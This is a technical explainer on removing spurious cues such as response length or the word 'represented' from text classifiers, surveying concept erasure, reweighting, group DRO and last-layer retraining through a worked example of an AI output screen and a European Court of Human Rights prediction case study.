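Adversarial training removed over half of the readable information about race in the sentiment task, but very little of the information about gender. The fresh discriminator for race in the sentiment task did even better on new messages, at 59.7%. Overfitting does not explain the gap, because fresh discriminators reached 58.1% to 64.3% on held-out portions of the encoders' own training data. A more likely explanation is that the encoder is trained only against the current discriminator, while a fresh one can learn from an encoder that has stopped changing.

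Elazar and Goldberg then tried larger discriminators, higher values of λ and several discriminators at once. Five discriminators lowered the figure from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder could not learn the main task. At λ = 5, sentiment accuracy stayed at 50%. No setting worked best for every cue, and none removed a cue completely.

The leftover information was often in rare words. The researchers trained ten new discriminators and compared the messages for which at least nine correctly identified the author's race with those on which the discriminators were split. The first group contained rarer words. The encoder had probably seen those words too seldom to learn to hide what they revealed. An output screen could have the same problem with stock phrases that appear in only a few responses.

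In another version of the experiment, the cue (race) matched the label (sentiment) in 80% of the training messages. A newly trained discriminator predicted race with 73.5% accuracy from an ordinary encoder, 60.6% from an encoder trained against one discriminator, and 58.6% from an encoder trained against five. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested these new discriminators on balanced data. On the unbalanced data, a discriminator could have predicted race correctly 80% of the time from sentiment alone.

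### Why a discriminator learns core features

A newly trained discriminator can detect a cue in the representation even if the final layer gives that cue no weight. Kumar and colleagues therefore object to treating detection as proof that removal failed. Their main argument is that when the label and cue are correlated, the discriminator also learns core features, even if they cannot improve its accuracy, so what it detects may not be the cue.

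They prove this under conditions that should make the discriminator's job easy:

- The encoder is frozen, and its representation keeps core features and cue features in separate components, centred on zero.
- The cue features alone let a linear discriminator classify the cue perfectly, so core features cannot improve its accuracy.
- The discriminator trains for the widest *margin*, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. Under mild conditions, training with cross-entropy for long enough has the same result on data that a linear classifier can separate.
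- Among the examples nearest the boundary of a discriminator that uses only the cue, the core features also separate the two values of the cue.

The correlation enters the proof through the last condition, which has to hold only for the examples nearest the discriminator's boundary. The worked example meets this condition. The discriminator with weights (0, 1) has its boundary at 500 words, and the nearest responses are the 800 with 400 or 600 words, at a distance of 1. Among these, every long response is harmful and every short one is harmless. The 200 exceptions are farther away, at a distance of 3.

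Tilting the weights slightly towards content, to (0.14, 0.99), increases the distance to the nearest responses from 1 to 1.13. It moves the exceptions closer, from 3 to 2.83, but they are still farther from the boundary than the nearest responses. The margin is widest with equal weights on content and length, when all four groups are 1.41 from the boundary. This is the direction (1, 1) that did so much damage in the table. Kumar and colleagues use the same argument to prove the general case, that some small tilt towards the core features always widens the margin of a discriminator that uses only the cue.

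INLP's first projection therefore harms the core features. If the discriminator uses both kinds of feature, the projection mixes them, and later projections cannot separate them. Suppose a screen flags a response when the first number is positive. Length has no effect on the result before the projection, but the projection moves a harmful 700-word response from (1, 2) to (−0.5, 0.5), so the screen no longer flags it. In the extreme case where the discriminator uses only core features, the projection damages those and leaves the cue intact. Each further round that removes a new direction also shrinks the representation, and enough rounds can reduce it to zero.

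For adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues prove that an encoder can still use the cue and have a wider margin on the main task than a clean encoder, while the discriminator is exactly as accurate on both. Under further assumptions about the examples nearest the boundary, this encoder also does better than the clean one on the combined training objective. The proof covers a linear layer on top of a frozen encoder, so it doesn't show that a fully trainable network must end up using the cue.

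### The experiments and the spuriousness score

Kumar and colleagues tested the argument without those restrictions, using the language model RoBERTa as the encoder for three sets of real text. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the label was whether the second sentence contradicted the first, and the cue was a negation word such as "never". The other two sets came from Elazar and Goldberg's Twitter data, where gender was the cue for mentions and race the cue for sentiment. They also used a synthetic task, in which the label was whether a sentence contained number words such as "fifteen" and the cue was sentence length.

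One experiment tested INLP (iterative null-space projection) on a clean classifier, trained on examples that all had the same value of the cue. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. INLP was run on data in which the label and the cue agreed in 50% (no correlation) to 99% of examples. On MultiNLI, the classifier ended at chance for every setting except 50%. On both Twitter datasets, correlated data brought accuracy below 60%. On the synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every strength of correlation tested, and faster when the correlation was stronger. Retraining the final layer after each projection did not prevent the loss.

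Stopping early isn't a safe alternative. When 80% of the synthetic examples agreed, accuracy on the main task began to drop after about seven rounds. By then, changing only a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before erasure began.

To measure reliance on the cue in real text, Kumar and colleagues define a *spuriousness score*:

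ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(S_min) ÷ Acc*(S_min)|

S_min is the set of examples that go against the correlation, such as long harmless and short harmful responses. Acc_f is the accuracy of the classifier being tested, and Acc* is the accuracy of a clean classifier. If the tested classifier gets 60% of S_min right and the clean one gets 80%, the score is |1 − 0.75| = 0.25. A score of zero means the two are equally accurate on S_min.

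On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score compared with ordinary training, but left it well above zero. On the Twitter datasets, it did not significantly reduce the score. On the synthetic task, the score was zero with ordinary training and rose with adversarial training. Adversarial training also made a clean MultiNLI classifier start to use negation words.

In the synthetic task, where the researchers could change the cue directly, the score correlated at 0.83 with the resulting change in predictions. But general damage to the screen can also raise the score. A screen reduced to guessing would get about 50% of the exceptions right, compared with 80% for a clean screen, which gives a score of 0.375 even though the guesses ignore length. A developer would therefore also need to check accuracy on the other examples.

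These results also weaken a common test of whether a model uses a cue, which is to erase the cue and see whether accuracy drops. INLP lowered the accuracy of classifiers that had never used the erased cue, so a drop after erasing length would be weak evidence that an output screen relies on length.

This criticism applies less to Elazar and Goldberg's main finding, because they trained their fresh discriminators on balanced data, where the label did not help predict the cue. The representations did retain information about race, gender and age, although the experiment doesn't show how much the classifiers used it.

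### Separating the cue from the core feature

Balancing the data helps erasure for the same reason. If the developer weights the four groups in the worked example equally, the average long response is (0, 2) and the average short one is (0, −2). These averages differ only in length, so LEACE now removes length and keeps content. Kumar and colleagues' MultiNLI result also supports balancing, since INLP did not damage the classifier when the label and the cue were uncorrelated.

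However, balancing the group sizes does not always fix INLP. The widest margin depends on where the examples are, not how many there are, so a discriminator trained to maximize the margin would still learn (1, 1). Balancing is also impossible if a group is empty, as in the original version of the worked example.

Ravfogel and colleagues had already suggested training the discriminator in each round only on examples with one randomly chosen label. In the worked example, the two groups of harmful responses are at (1, 1) and (1, −3), which differ only in length. The discriminator therefore has to use length, so the projection removes length and keeps content. Length is then no longer readable within either label, and the procedure stops.

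He and colleagues prove that this goal conflicts with LEACE's. LEACE makes the average representation the same for short and long responses overall, while the alternative makes it the same within each label. Suppose the within-label condition holds, so that harmful responses average a and harmless ones average b, whatever their length. In the worked example, 80% of long responses and 20% of short ones are harmful, so the average representation is 0.8a + 0.2b for long responses and 0.2a + 0.8b for short ones. These are equal only if a = b, which leaves a linear screen no signal for harm to learn from. Whenever cue and label are associated, a developer who wants to keep that linear signal can satisfy only one of the two conditions.

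In the worked example, LEACE's result fits the theorem, since it kept the signal for harm but left long and short harmful responses at different points, (0.4, −0.4) and (1.6, −1.6). SPLINCE, a variant described by He and colleagues, keeps LEACE's guarantee and also preserves the representation's covariance with the task label. The theorem implies that if the cue and the label are associated, SPLINCE must also leave the cue linearly readable within at least one label.

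TC-LEACE, a variant by He and colleagues, equalises the averages within each label instead. They tested both methods on 85 pairs of attributes in face images and on chest X-rays in which the label was a collapsed lung and the cue was a chest tube. After LEACE, tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost after LEACE, without making tubes much easier to detect within each diagnosis. On the face images, its advantage was mostly in pairs of strongly associated attributes. The researchers did not test either method on text.

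In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) look for the directions of the cue and the label together, and require them to be perpendicular. Their method removes a direction only if it predicts the cue significantly better than guessing and better than it predicts the label. They repeated the clean-classifier test on MultiNLI, with two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence as the cue. Only their method left the clean classifier's performance intact. INLP, LEACE and another linear method did more damage as the correlation between the cue and the label grew.

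But when the classifier had already learned the cue, the method did only about as well as LEACE on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suspect that training BERT on correlated text makes the directions of the label and the cue overlap. If so, the method's requirement that these directions be perpendicular would be hardest to meet in the classifiers that most need the cue removed.

### Nonlinear erasure

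Linear erasure is enough when the edited representation goes straight to a linear final layer, because that layer cannot apply the more complicated rule that recovered length in the worked example. If the developer edits an earlier layer, the later layers could learn to apply that rule. To address this, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer, but they leave open whether further training could get around this by encoding the cue nonlinearly.

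They also conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear discriminator from detecting the cue without destroying other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the cue in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, published in 2025, still described the problem as largely open.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear discriminator with a neural network and uses its gradients to project each representation separately, partly to avoid the shrinkage that Kumar and colleagues described. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) keeps the edit linear to limit damage to other information, but chooses it to hide the cue from nonlinear discriminators. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the cue gradually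 and measure how much task performance drops at each stage. They report a better tradeoff between removing the cue and preserving task performance than earlier methods achieved, especially with representations from more capable models, which keep different features more separate.

According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure. The paper proposes a method, with its own guarantees, that uses an encoder and decoder to produce a representation independent of the cue.

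Complete erasure would still limit a screen's accuracy when the cue and the label are correlated. The screen would have to flag short and long responses at the same rate, and by Zhao and Gordon's bound it could be at most 70% accurate in this version of the worked example. The screen that used LEACE's output could be right every time only because a nonlinear discriminator could still detect length in that output.

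## Changing the training data or the loss

Erasure did the most damage when the label and the cue were correlated in the data. A developer can also deal with that correlation directly by changing the training examples or how much each one counts towards the loss. This doesn't require a discriminator or any edits to the screen's representation.

### Deleting or masking the cue

If the cue is a phrase such as "In summary,", the developer can delete it from every response or replace it with a placeholder, as researchers have done with revealing phrases in tribunal judgments. This requires a list of the phrases and a reliable way to find them.

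Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, masked the backgrounds in photographs of landbirds and waterbirds with plain grey. A network trained on unmasked photographs, where the background matched the bird 95% of the time, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on unmasked test photographs and 93.7% on masked ones. A network trained only on masked photographs scored 95.5% on masked test photographs but 75.2% on unmasked ones. A developer who masks the training data should therefore also mask the inputs the classifier receives in deployment.

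The mask itself can become a cue. In another experiment, the cue was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of each image, and the researchers blacked out that half. They point out that a network could still use the black half, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0 and so looks more like an empty image. In text, a placeholder that always replaces "In summary," predicts the label exactly as well as the phrase did. Deleting the phrase avoids this problem but leaves the summary that followed it.

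Length is harder to mask. Cutting every response to 300 words would discard any harmful content after that point, and responses shorter than that would still differ in length.

### Reweighting groups

A developer who has recorded the cue for every training example can make the rare groups count for more. The usual weight is inversely proportional to the size of the group, so that every group has the same total weight. For the original 1,000 responses, this gives:

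| Group | Responses | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, harmless | 500 | 0.67 | 333 |
| Long, harmful | 450 | 0.74 | 333 |
| Long, harmless | 50 | 6.67 | 333 |
| Short, harmful | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The rule "long means harmful" now correctly classifies only 67% of the total weight, down from 95%. Among long responses, harmful and harmless ones have equal weight, so length no longer helps the screen classify them.

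A developer can get a similar effect by *subsampling*, which means keeping the same number of examples from each group. Here, the developer would keep 50 from each of the three non-empty groups and discard 850 of the 1,000 responses.

### Optimising for the worst group

A small group is not always the hardest one to classify. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) therefore bases the weights on each group's current loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as a minimum over models of the loss in the worst group:

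min_θ max_g (1 ÷ n_g) Σ_{i in g} L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f_θ is the model, and n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The sum adds the loss L for each text xᵢ and its label yᵢ in that group.

Suppose the screen has learned only length and gives every long response a 90% chance of being harmful. Its average loss is about 0 on short harmless responses, 0.105 on long harmful ones and 2.303 on long harmless ones. Ordinary training keeps the 90% prediction, which gives an average loss of 0.163 overall. Group DRO instead minimizes the worst group's loss, which is 2.303 here. Lowering the prediction to 50% reduces the worst group's loss to 0.693 but raises the overall average to 0.347. To reduce the worst group's loss further, the screen has to use the content of the responses.

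Always training on the worst group can be unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight q for each group. Each update multiplies a group's q by e^(η × loss), where η sets the step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The model's own update is then proportional to q. If the three groups start with equal weights and η is 1, the multipliers are 1, 1.11 and 10, so the long harmless responses hold 83% of the weight after one update to each group. A smaller η makes this shift more gradual.

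Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training and with reweighting by group size. They used the bird photographs, celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour with gender as the cue, and MultiNLI with negation words as the cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
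| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On MultiNLI, the only text dataset, reweighting did worse than no correction. The smallest of its six groups had 1,521 of 206,175 training examples, so sampling the groups equally made each example in that group count about 23 times as much as usual. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the model fitted the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoided this and lowered average accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.4%.

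These gains depended on stopping the model from fitting its training data perfectly. Once a large network has memorised the exceptions, the loss in every group is close to zero, so reweighting and group DRO have little effect. When Sagawa and colleagues trained until the models fitted the data, group DRO reached 66.4% on MultiNLI and ordinary training reached 65.7%. Stopping training early raised group DRO to 77.7% but ordinary training only to 66.0%. A much stronger penalty on large weights also worked for the image models but did not help the text model.

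A classifier can memorise small groups most easily, so low training loss on them is weaker evidence that it will do well on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C ÷ √n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. With C = 1, this adds 0.141 for the 50 long harmless responses and 0.045 for the 500 short ones. On the bird photographs, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

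Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but the finished screen can classify new responses without one. Supplementary experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that group DRO can still work when the groups are imperfectly specified.

### The empty group

Neither method can repair the original screen, because its training data contains no short harmful responses. Reweighting has no examples in that group to upweight. Group DRO can't compute a loss for the group, so it takes the maximum over the other three. With either method, training won't penalise a screen that flags only long harmful responses, whatever weights are used.

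When the training data contains no short harmful responses, reweighting can make length independent of the label only by discarding all the short responses or all the harmful ones. Independence requires the weighted share of short harmful responses to equal the weighted share of short responses times the weighted share of harmful ones. The first share is zero, so one of the other two must also be zero.

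The developer could train on the 500 long responses alone, which would stop the screen from learning that short responses are harmless. But the screen would then have to extrapolate from long responses to short ones, and the developer would have no short harmful responses to test it on.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

The developer therefore needs new examples. One way to get them is to change the cue in an existing response and keep the label. The original and the edited version form a *counterfactual pair*.

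Suppose the developer adds a shortened copy of every long response and a lengthened copy of every short one, without changing whether they are harmful. The data set grows to 2,000 responses, with 450 short and 450 long harmful ones, and 550 short and 550 long harmless ones. The rule "long means harmful" is now right half the time, and a screen that passes every short response misses 450 harmful ones in training.

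Editing training examples to change a spurious cue works only if the labels stay correct, so someone has to check them after the edit. For example, shortening instructions for a weapon might remove the step that made them usable, and a harmless text would then enter the data labelled as harmful.

The edit can also introduce a new cue. If a language model does the rewriting, all 450 short harmful responses will be in its style, compared with 50 of the 550 short harmless ones. The screen could learn that a short response in that style is harmful. To prevent this, the developer could have the same model paraphrase the original short responses without changing their length.

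Another form of augmentation blends existing examples. Ye and colleagues describe LISA, which mixes pairs that have the same label but come from different domains, or the same domain but different labels. This can weaken a correlation, but if the data contains no short harmful responses, blending cannot supply one to mix.

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) produces counterfactuals without a list of cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes how it works for images. A generator makes small, realistic changes to an image until the classifier changes its verdict. A teacher, normally a human expert, then decides whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the classifier has reacted to something irrelevant, and the altered image is added to the training data with its original label.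 The method can fill an empty group, but it depends on a good generator and a teacher who does not rely on the same cue.

### Retraining only the final layer

New examples are expensive, so Kirichenko and colleagues' *deep feature reweighting* (DFR) has the advantage of needing few of them, because it uses balanced data only for the final layer. The developer trains the whole classifier in the usual way, then discards the final layer, freezes the encoder and trains a new final layer on a small set with equally many examples from each group. Only the examples in this set need to be labeled for the cue.

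The method assumes that the encoder has learned the core feature and that the old final layer gave it too little weight. The masking experiment supports this, because the network learned to recognise the birds even when every training photograph of a landbird had a land background and every one of a waterbird had a water background. Its worst-group accuracy was 94% on grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4% on ordinary ones.

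A new final layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on the bird photographs and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. CivilComments is closer to output screening, since its labels record whether an online comment is toxic. Its spurious cues are mentions of groups of people, such as women or Muslims. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, about the same as the 69.9% that the paper lists for group DRO, but average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

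The developer of the original screen could collect 100 short harmful responses and combine them with 100 from each of the other groups. But there are only 50 long harmless responses, so the developer would have to collect 50 more or reduce every group to 50. The examples should also be new to the encoder, because Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly better results with held-out data than with data already used in training.

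A new final layer can only use features that the encoder has learned. In one set of experiments, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and the object that determined the label in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the original classifier's worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining the final layer recovered most of the lost accuracy when the objects were other digits or items of clothing, but less when they were cars and trucks, which are harder to recognise. When the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training images, retraining worked well for all three kinds of object. Retraining could also be less effective for an output screen whose encoder has learned little about harmful content.

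In tests on medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining the last layer could improve worst-group accuracy but that the classifier remained susceptible to spurious cues.

### Training beside a weak model

Another approach lets a second model learn the cue so that the main model has less reason to. The developer trains a small model to predict the label from the cue alone, then trains the main model in combination with it. After training, the developer discards the small model. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) combines the two as a *product of experts*:

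p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p is the main model's probability for each label, b is the small model's, and softmax rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the same as multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling. If the main model gives a long response a 60% chance of being harmful and the small model gives it 90%, the products are 0.54 for "harmful" and 0.04 for "harmless", so the combined probability of harm is 93%. Training adjusts the main model so that the combined probabilities, p̂, fit the correct labels.

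In the worked example, the small model gives long responses a 90% chance of being harmful and short ones a chance close to zero. The main model starts at 50% for every response, so at first p̂ equals b. The main model therefore starts with the same pulls as an ordinary screen that has already learned length. These pulls cancel for length and favour harmful content, so the main model can learn content without first relying on length.

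However, the combined probability for a short response is close to zero whatever the main model predicts. Short responses therefore have almost no effect on the main model, as if the developer had discarded them. The model must again extrapolate from long responses to classify short harmful ones.

The justification for the formula assumes that, once the label is known, the cue is independent of the rest of the text. By Bayes' rule,

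p(y | text) ∝ p(y | rest of text) × p(y | cue) ÷ p(y)

where y is the label and ∝ means "is proportional to". If the small model supplies the part that depends on the cue, the main model should learn the part that depends on the rest of the text. Length is unlikely to meet this assumption, because a long harmful response usually contains more detail than a short one.

This version needs a record of the cue. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trains a weak model on the same examples as the main model, without naming any cue, and freezes it before combining the two. The weak model should pick up whatever is easiest to learn. If it is too weak to learn the cue, the main model can still learn it. If it is strong enough to recognise harmful content, training puts less pressure on the main model to learn that as well. Methods that guess the groups from a first model's errors run a similar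 risk.

### A comparison with very few exceptions

Most of the results above come from data sets with dozens to thousands of examples in the smallest group. Delzer and Bender used far fewer to test five correction methods: DFR, group DRO, CFKD and two methods that use a direction for the cue in the representation. They did not test adversarial training.

The first of those two, P-ClArC, projects the representation to remove the direction and then fine-tunes the later layers. The second, RR-ClArC, leaves the representation in place and adds a penalty to the loss:

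L = L_CE + λ (∇ₐf · v)²

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, v is the cue's direction and ∇ₐf is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the representation a. The penalty is large if moving the representation along v would change the output. Both methods estimate v from examples with the same label, so they can work when one group is empty. For the original screen, the developer could estimate the direction of length from the 550 harmless responses. The developer would need some short harmful responses to find out whether length has the same direction in harmful responses.

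The study used five image data sets:

- **Squares:** the label was the brightness of a small square and the cue was the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** the cue was the opacity of a watermark added to photographs of faces.
- **Blond:** the label was hair colour and the cue was gender.
- **Camelyon17:** the label was whether tissue contained cancer, and the cue was a colour cast that differed between two hospitals.
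- **Follicles:** the label was the maturity of an ovarian follicle and the cue was its size.

Delzer and Bender made two versions of each of the first four datasets. In the first version, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images. In the second, the cue was evenly split within one class but had the same value in 98% of the other class's images. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images (used to choose settings), with 8 training images and 2 validation images in each rare group. They did not change Follicles, which had more exceptions.

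They first trained a biased classifier on each of the nine resulting data sets, then applied every correction method to each classifier. DFR, group DRO and the two direction-based methods received the true groups. The averages below are computed from the accuracies in the study.

| Method | Average over the four groups | Worst group | Data sets with the best four-group average |
|---|---|---|---|
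| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% | – |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 |

Delzer and Bender rank CFKD first and RR-ClArC second, and they generally prefer group DRO to DFR. CFKD had an advantage because it added images to the rare groups, while the other methods had to rely on the few images already in those groups. But on one version of Camelyon17, CFKD left the four-group average at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not determine why, partly because judging the generated tissue images takes expert knowledge.

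The low scores for DFR and group DRO are partly due to the study's design. For DFR, Delzer and Bender took the balanced set from the original training data, which usually gave them 32 images that the classifier already labelled correctly. The loss was therefore too small to change the final layer much. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the classifier still made mistakes on them, DFR raised the four-group average from 72.5% to 82.7%. Developers normally use group DRO from the beginning of training, but the study applied it to a classifier that had already fitted most of the training data.

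CFKD's first place also warrants caution. Bender helped devise the method, and the teacher in the experiments was a model trained on balanced data, which a developer with only eight exceptions would not have. A human expert could replace that model but would have to judge thousands of altered images. The study also covered only one network architecture and no text, so the same ranking may not hold for classifiers that screen AI outputs.

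The shortage of exceptions made it hard to choose settings as well. With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a poor classifier can get both right by chance. RR-ClArC was especially sensitive to its settings, and a good validation score did not always mean a good test score. A developer who collects a few short harmful responses therefore can't use all of them for training, because choosing between corrected screens requires examples that none of them was trained on.

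## Removing known cues from predictions of European Court of Human Rights cases

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. A classifier that predicts its decisions from the facts of a case should rely on what happened to the applicant. T.Y.S.S and colleagues found that their classifiers also relied on paragraph numbers and on words such as "represented". Text length and the state accused also differed between outcomes. One of the researchers, a lawyer who had worked at the court, separated legally irrelevant words from relevant ones. The team deleted the paragraph numbers and used gradient reversal to reduce the classifiers' reliance on the other cues.

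### Four prediction tasks

The study used two public datasets, each with about 11,000 cases. The input was the section of a judgment that sets out the facts, which court staff finalise only after the decision. The classifiers had four tasks:

- **Binary violation:** did the court find a violation of any article of the Convention?
- **Allegation:** which articles did the applicant claim the state had violated?
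- **Article violation:** which articles did the court find the state had violated?
- **Violation given allegation:** which articles did the court find the state had violated, if the classifier also receives the applicant's allegations?

The binary task has its own dataset. The other three share a dataset that covers the ten articles most common in the court's work.

The fourth task exists because a classifier can do well on the third by recognising the topic of a complaint. Applicants alleged a violation of Article 6, the right to a fair trial, in 60% of the training cases, and the court found one in 85% of those. A classifier that predicts a violation whenever it recognises a fair-trial complaint will therefore usually be right, without using any fact that distinguishes successful complaints from unsuccessful ones. The share of alleged violations that the court upholds varies by article,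 from 87% for the protection of property to 31% for the ban on discrimination. A classifier given the allegations as an extra input can still learn these rates, but it no longer needs the text to find the topic.

### How inadmissible cases created cues

The court rejects many complaints as *inadmissible*, for example because the applicant missed a deadline or had not first tried the available remedies at home. It then doesn't decide whether the state violated the Convention. The binary dataset nevertheless labels these cases "non-violation", and they make up most of that class in the training data:

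| | Violation | Non-violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |
| Cases containing "represented" | 17% | 68% |

The differences in numbering and vocabulary come from the layout of the court's documents. In an admissible case, a section on procedure comes before the facts. It identifies the applicant and their lawyer and takes up the first few paragraph numbers. The dataset omits this section, so the facts start at a higher number and usually don't mention the lawyer. In an inadmissible case, the facts section normally opens with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. Inadmissible cases also tend to be shorter, because the court needs fewer facts to dismiss them.

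A rule that predicted "non-violation" whenever the word "represented" appeared would be right for about 75% of the training cases. (The paper's text links the word to the "positive" class, but its counts show the opposite.) The neural networks had also learned this cue. When the researchers inserted "represented" into the facts of a case where the court had found a violation, the predicted label flipped.

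Admissibility is thus a confounder. The accused state's identity correlates with the outcome for a different reason, because applicants bring certain kinds of complaint mainly against a few governments. It should not affect a judge's decision, but it is harder to separate from core features because some relevant facts, such as prison overcrowding, are also more common in particular states. Using gradient reversal to remove information about the country may therefore remove information about those facts too.

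Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) later found, in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, that the labels were even less reliable. They rechecked the binary dataset and counted only 652 genuine non-violations among the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations. Most of the others were inadmissible. In some, the court had found a violation, but the keywords used for labelling did not match the wording of its conclusion.

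The label "non-violation" therefore mostly meant that a case was inadmissible, and a low paragraph number was good evidence of inadmissibility. Hiding the number from the classifier does not correct the label. A developer who wants to predict violations has to remove or relabel the inadmissible cases, as Namazov and colleagues did in a new dataset of 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The article-specific data needs less correction. T.Y.S.S and colleagues say it contains only admissible cases, and in a related dataset from 2021, Namazov and colleagues confirmed 726 of the 762 non-violations in the training set.

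### How the researchers found the words

Country and text length are easy to record for every case, but nobody had a list of the words that gave away the outcome. T.Y.S.S and colleagues produced one with *decision trees*, simple classifiers that apply a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, in this case each about a word in the text. The trees had a depth of three, so each applied at most three tests to any one case and could use at most seven different words overall.

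The researchers trained a decision tree to predict the outcome, recorded the words it used, removed those words from the data and trained another tree. Repeating this finds strong predictors that a single large tree might miss. The questions near the top of a tree separate the labels best, while those lower down apply to smaller and smaller subsets of cases.

A second measure, *local mutual information* (LMI), kept very rare words off the list:

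LMI(t, y) = p(t, y) × log[p(t | y) ÷ p(t)]

Here t is a word and y is a label. The logarithm measures how much more common the word is with that label than in the data as a whole. Multiplying by p(t, y), the probability of finding the word and the label together, gives more weight to common words.

The counts for "represented" show the effect if we treat the share of cases containing a word as its probability. The word appears in 68% of non-violation cases and 42.5% of all cases, and 34% of all cases both contain it and are labeled "non-violation". Its LMI for that label is therefore 0.34 × ln(0.68 ÷ 0.425) = 0.16. A word that appears in only ten cases, all non-violations, has a larger logarithm (0.69 compared with 0.47), but its LMI is only about 0.001 because ten cases are 0.14% of the data. For the binary task, the researchers scored each word by the difference between its LMIs for the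 two labels.

The legal expert then sorted the remaining words into relevant and spurious ones. She counted a word as relevant if it could, taken by itself, form part of legal reasoning. Sorting words takes much less work than marking up whole judgments or writing counterfactual versions of them.

For the binary task, the expert classified eight words as spurious: "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Several of these clearly come from the standard opening sentence of inadmissible cases. The lists for the article-specific tasks are more debatable. They include "arrested", "detained" and "investigation", as well as "religious", which she rejected because the word alone does not indicate the content of a legal rule.

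Article 5 of the Convention protects the right to liberty, so whether the authorities detained someone is often central to a complaint under it. A discriminator trained to detect "detained" could therefore make the encoder hide a core feature. This problem comes from judging words without their context. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked legal experts to highlight relevant passages for *From Dissonance to Insights*, and their guidelines gave a sentence about a woman "taken into custody" as an example.

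The tree procedure also worked less well when the label depended on the topic. In the binary task, the trees' performance dropped steeply after the fifth round, which suggests that the researchers had removed the strongest individual words by then. In the allegation task, performance barely declined. Each time the researchers removed words about policing or court proceedings, the next tree used other words on the same topics.

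### Effects on prediction

T.Y.S.S and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on texts without paragraph numbers. They then added their discriminators for country, length and vocabulary to the second network. All the networks used an encoder built on LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text. BERT can read only 512 tokens at once, so the encoder processed each document in pieces and then combined them.

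The table gives macro-F1 on the test set, as a percentage.

| Task | Ordinary network | Numbers deleted | Numbers deleted, all discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary violation | 81.2 | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| Allegation | 68.4 | 66.9 | 66.8 |
| Article violation | 58.8 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| Violation given allegation | 68.2 | 67.3 | 69.3 |

Adding all the discriminators to the ordinary network changed no score by more than two points. The researchers also calculated a stricter macro-F1 that leaves out cases where the applicant had not alleged a violation of the article in question, to test whether a classifier can tell successful allegations from unsuccessful ones. With all the discriminators, this score fell from 55.3 to 53.7 for article violation and rose from 59.0 to 60.6 when the network received the allegations. In that last task, the network with only the length discriminator scored slightly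 higher, at 61.2.

The test data contain the same cues as the training data, so the researchers also tested the ordinary network for the binary task on texts without paragraph numbers. Its macro-F1 dropped by about 30 points, to 51.2. The network trained without the numbers scored 82.7 on such texts, so the texts contained enough other information to predict the labels about as well as with the numbers.

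The drop shows that the ordinary network's predictions depended heavily on the paragraph numbers, although the network may also have used missing numbers as a cue. Some inadmissible cases are too short to contain paragraph numbers, so deleting the numbers may have made admissible cases look inadmissible.

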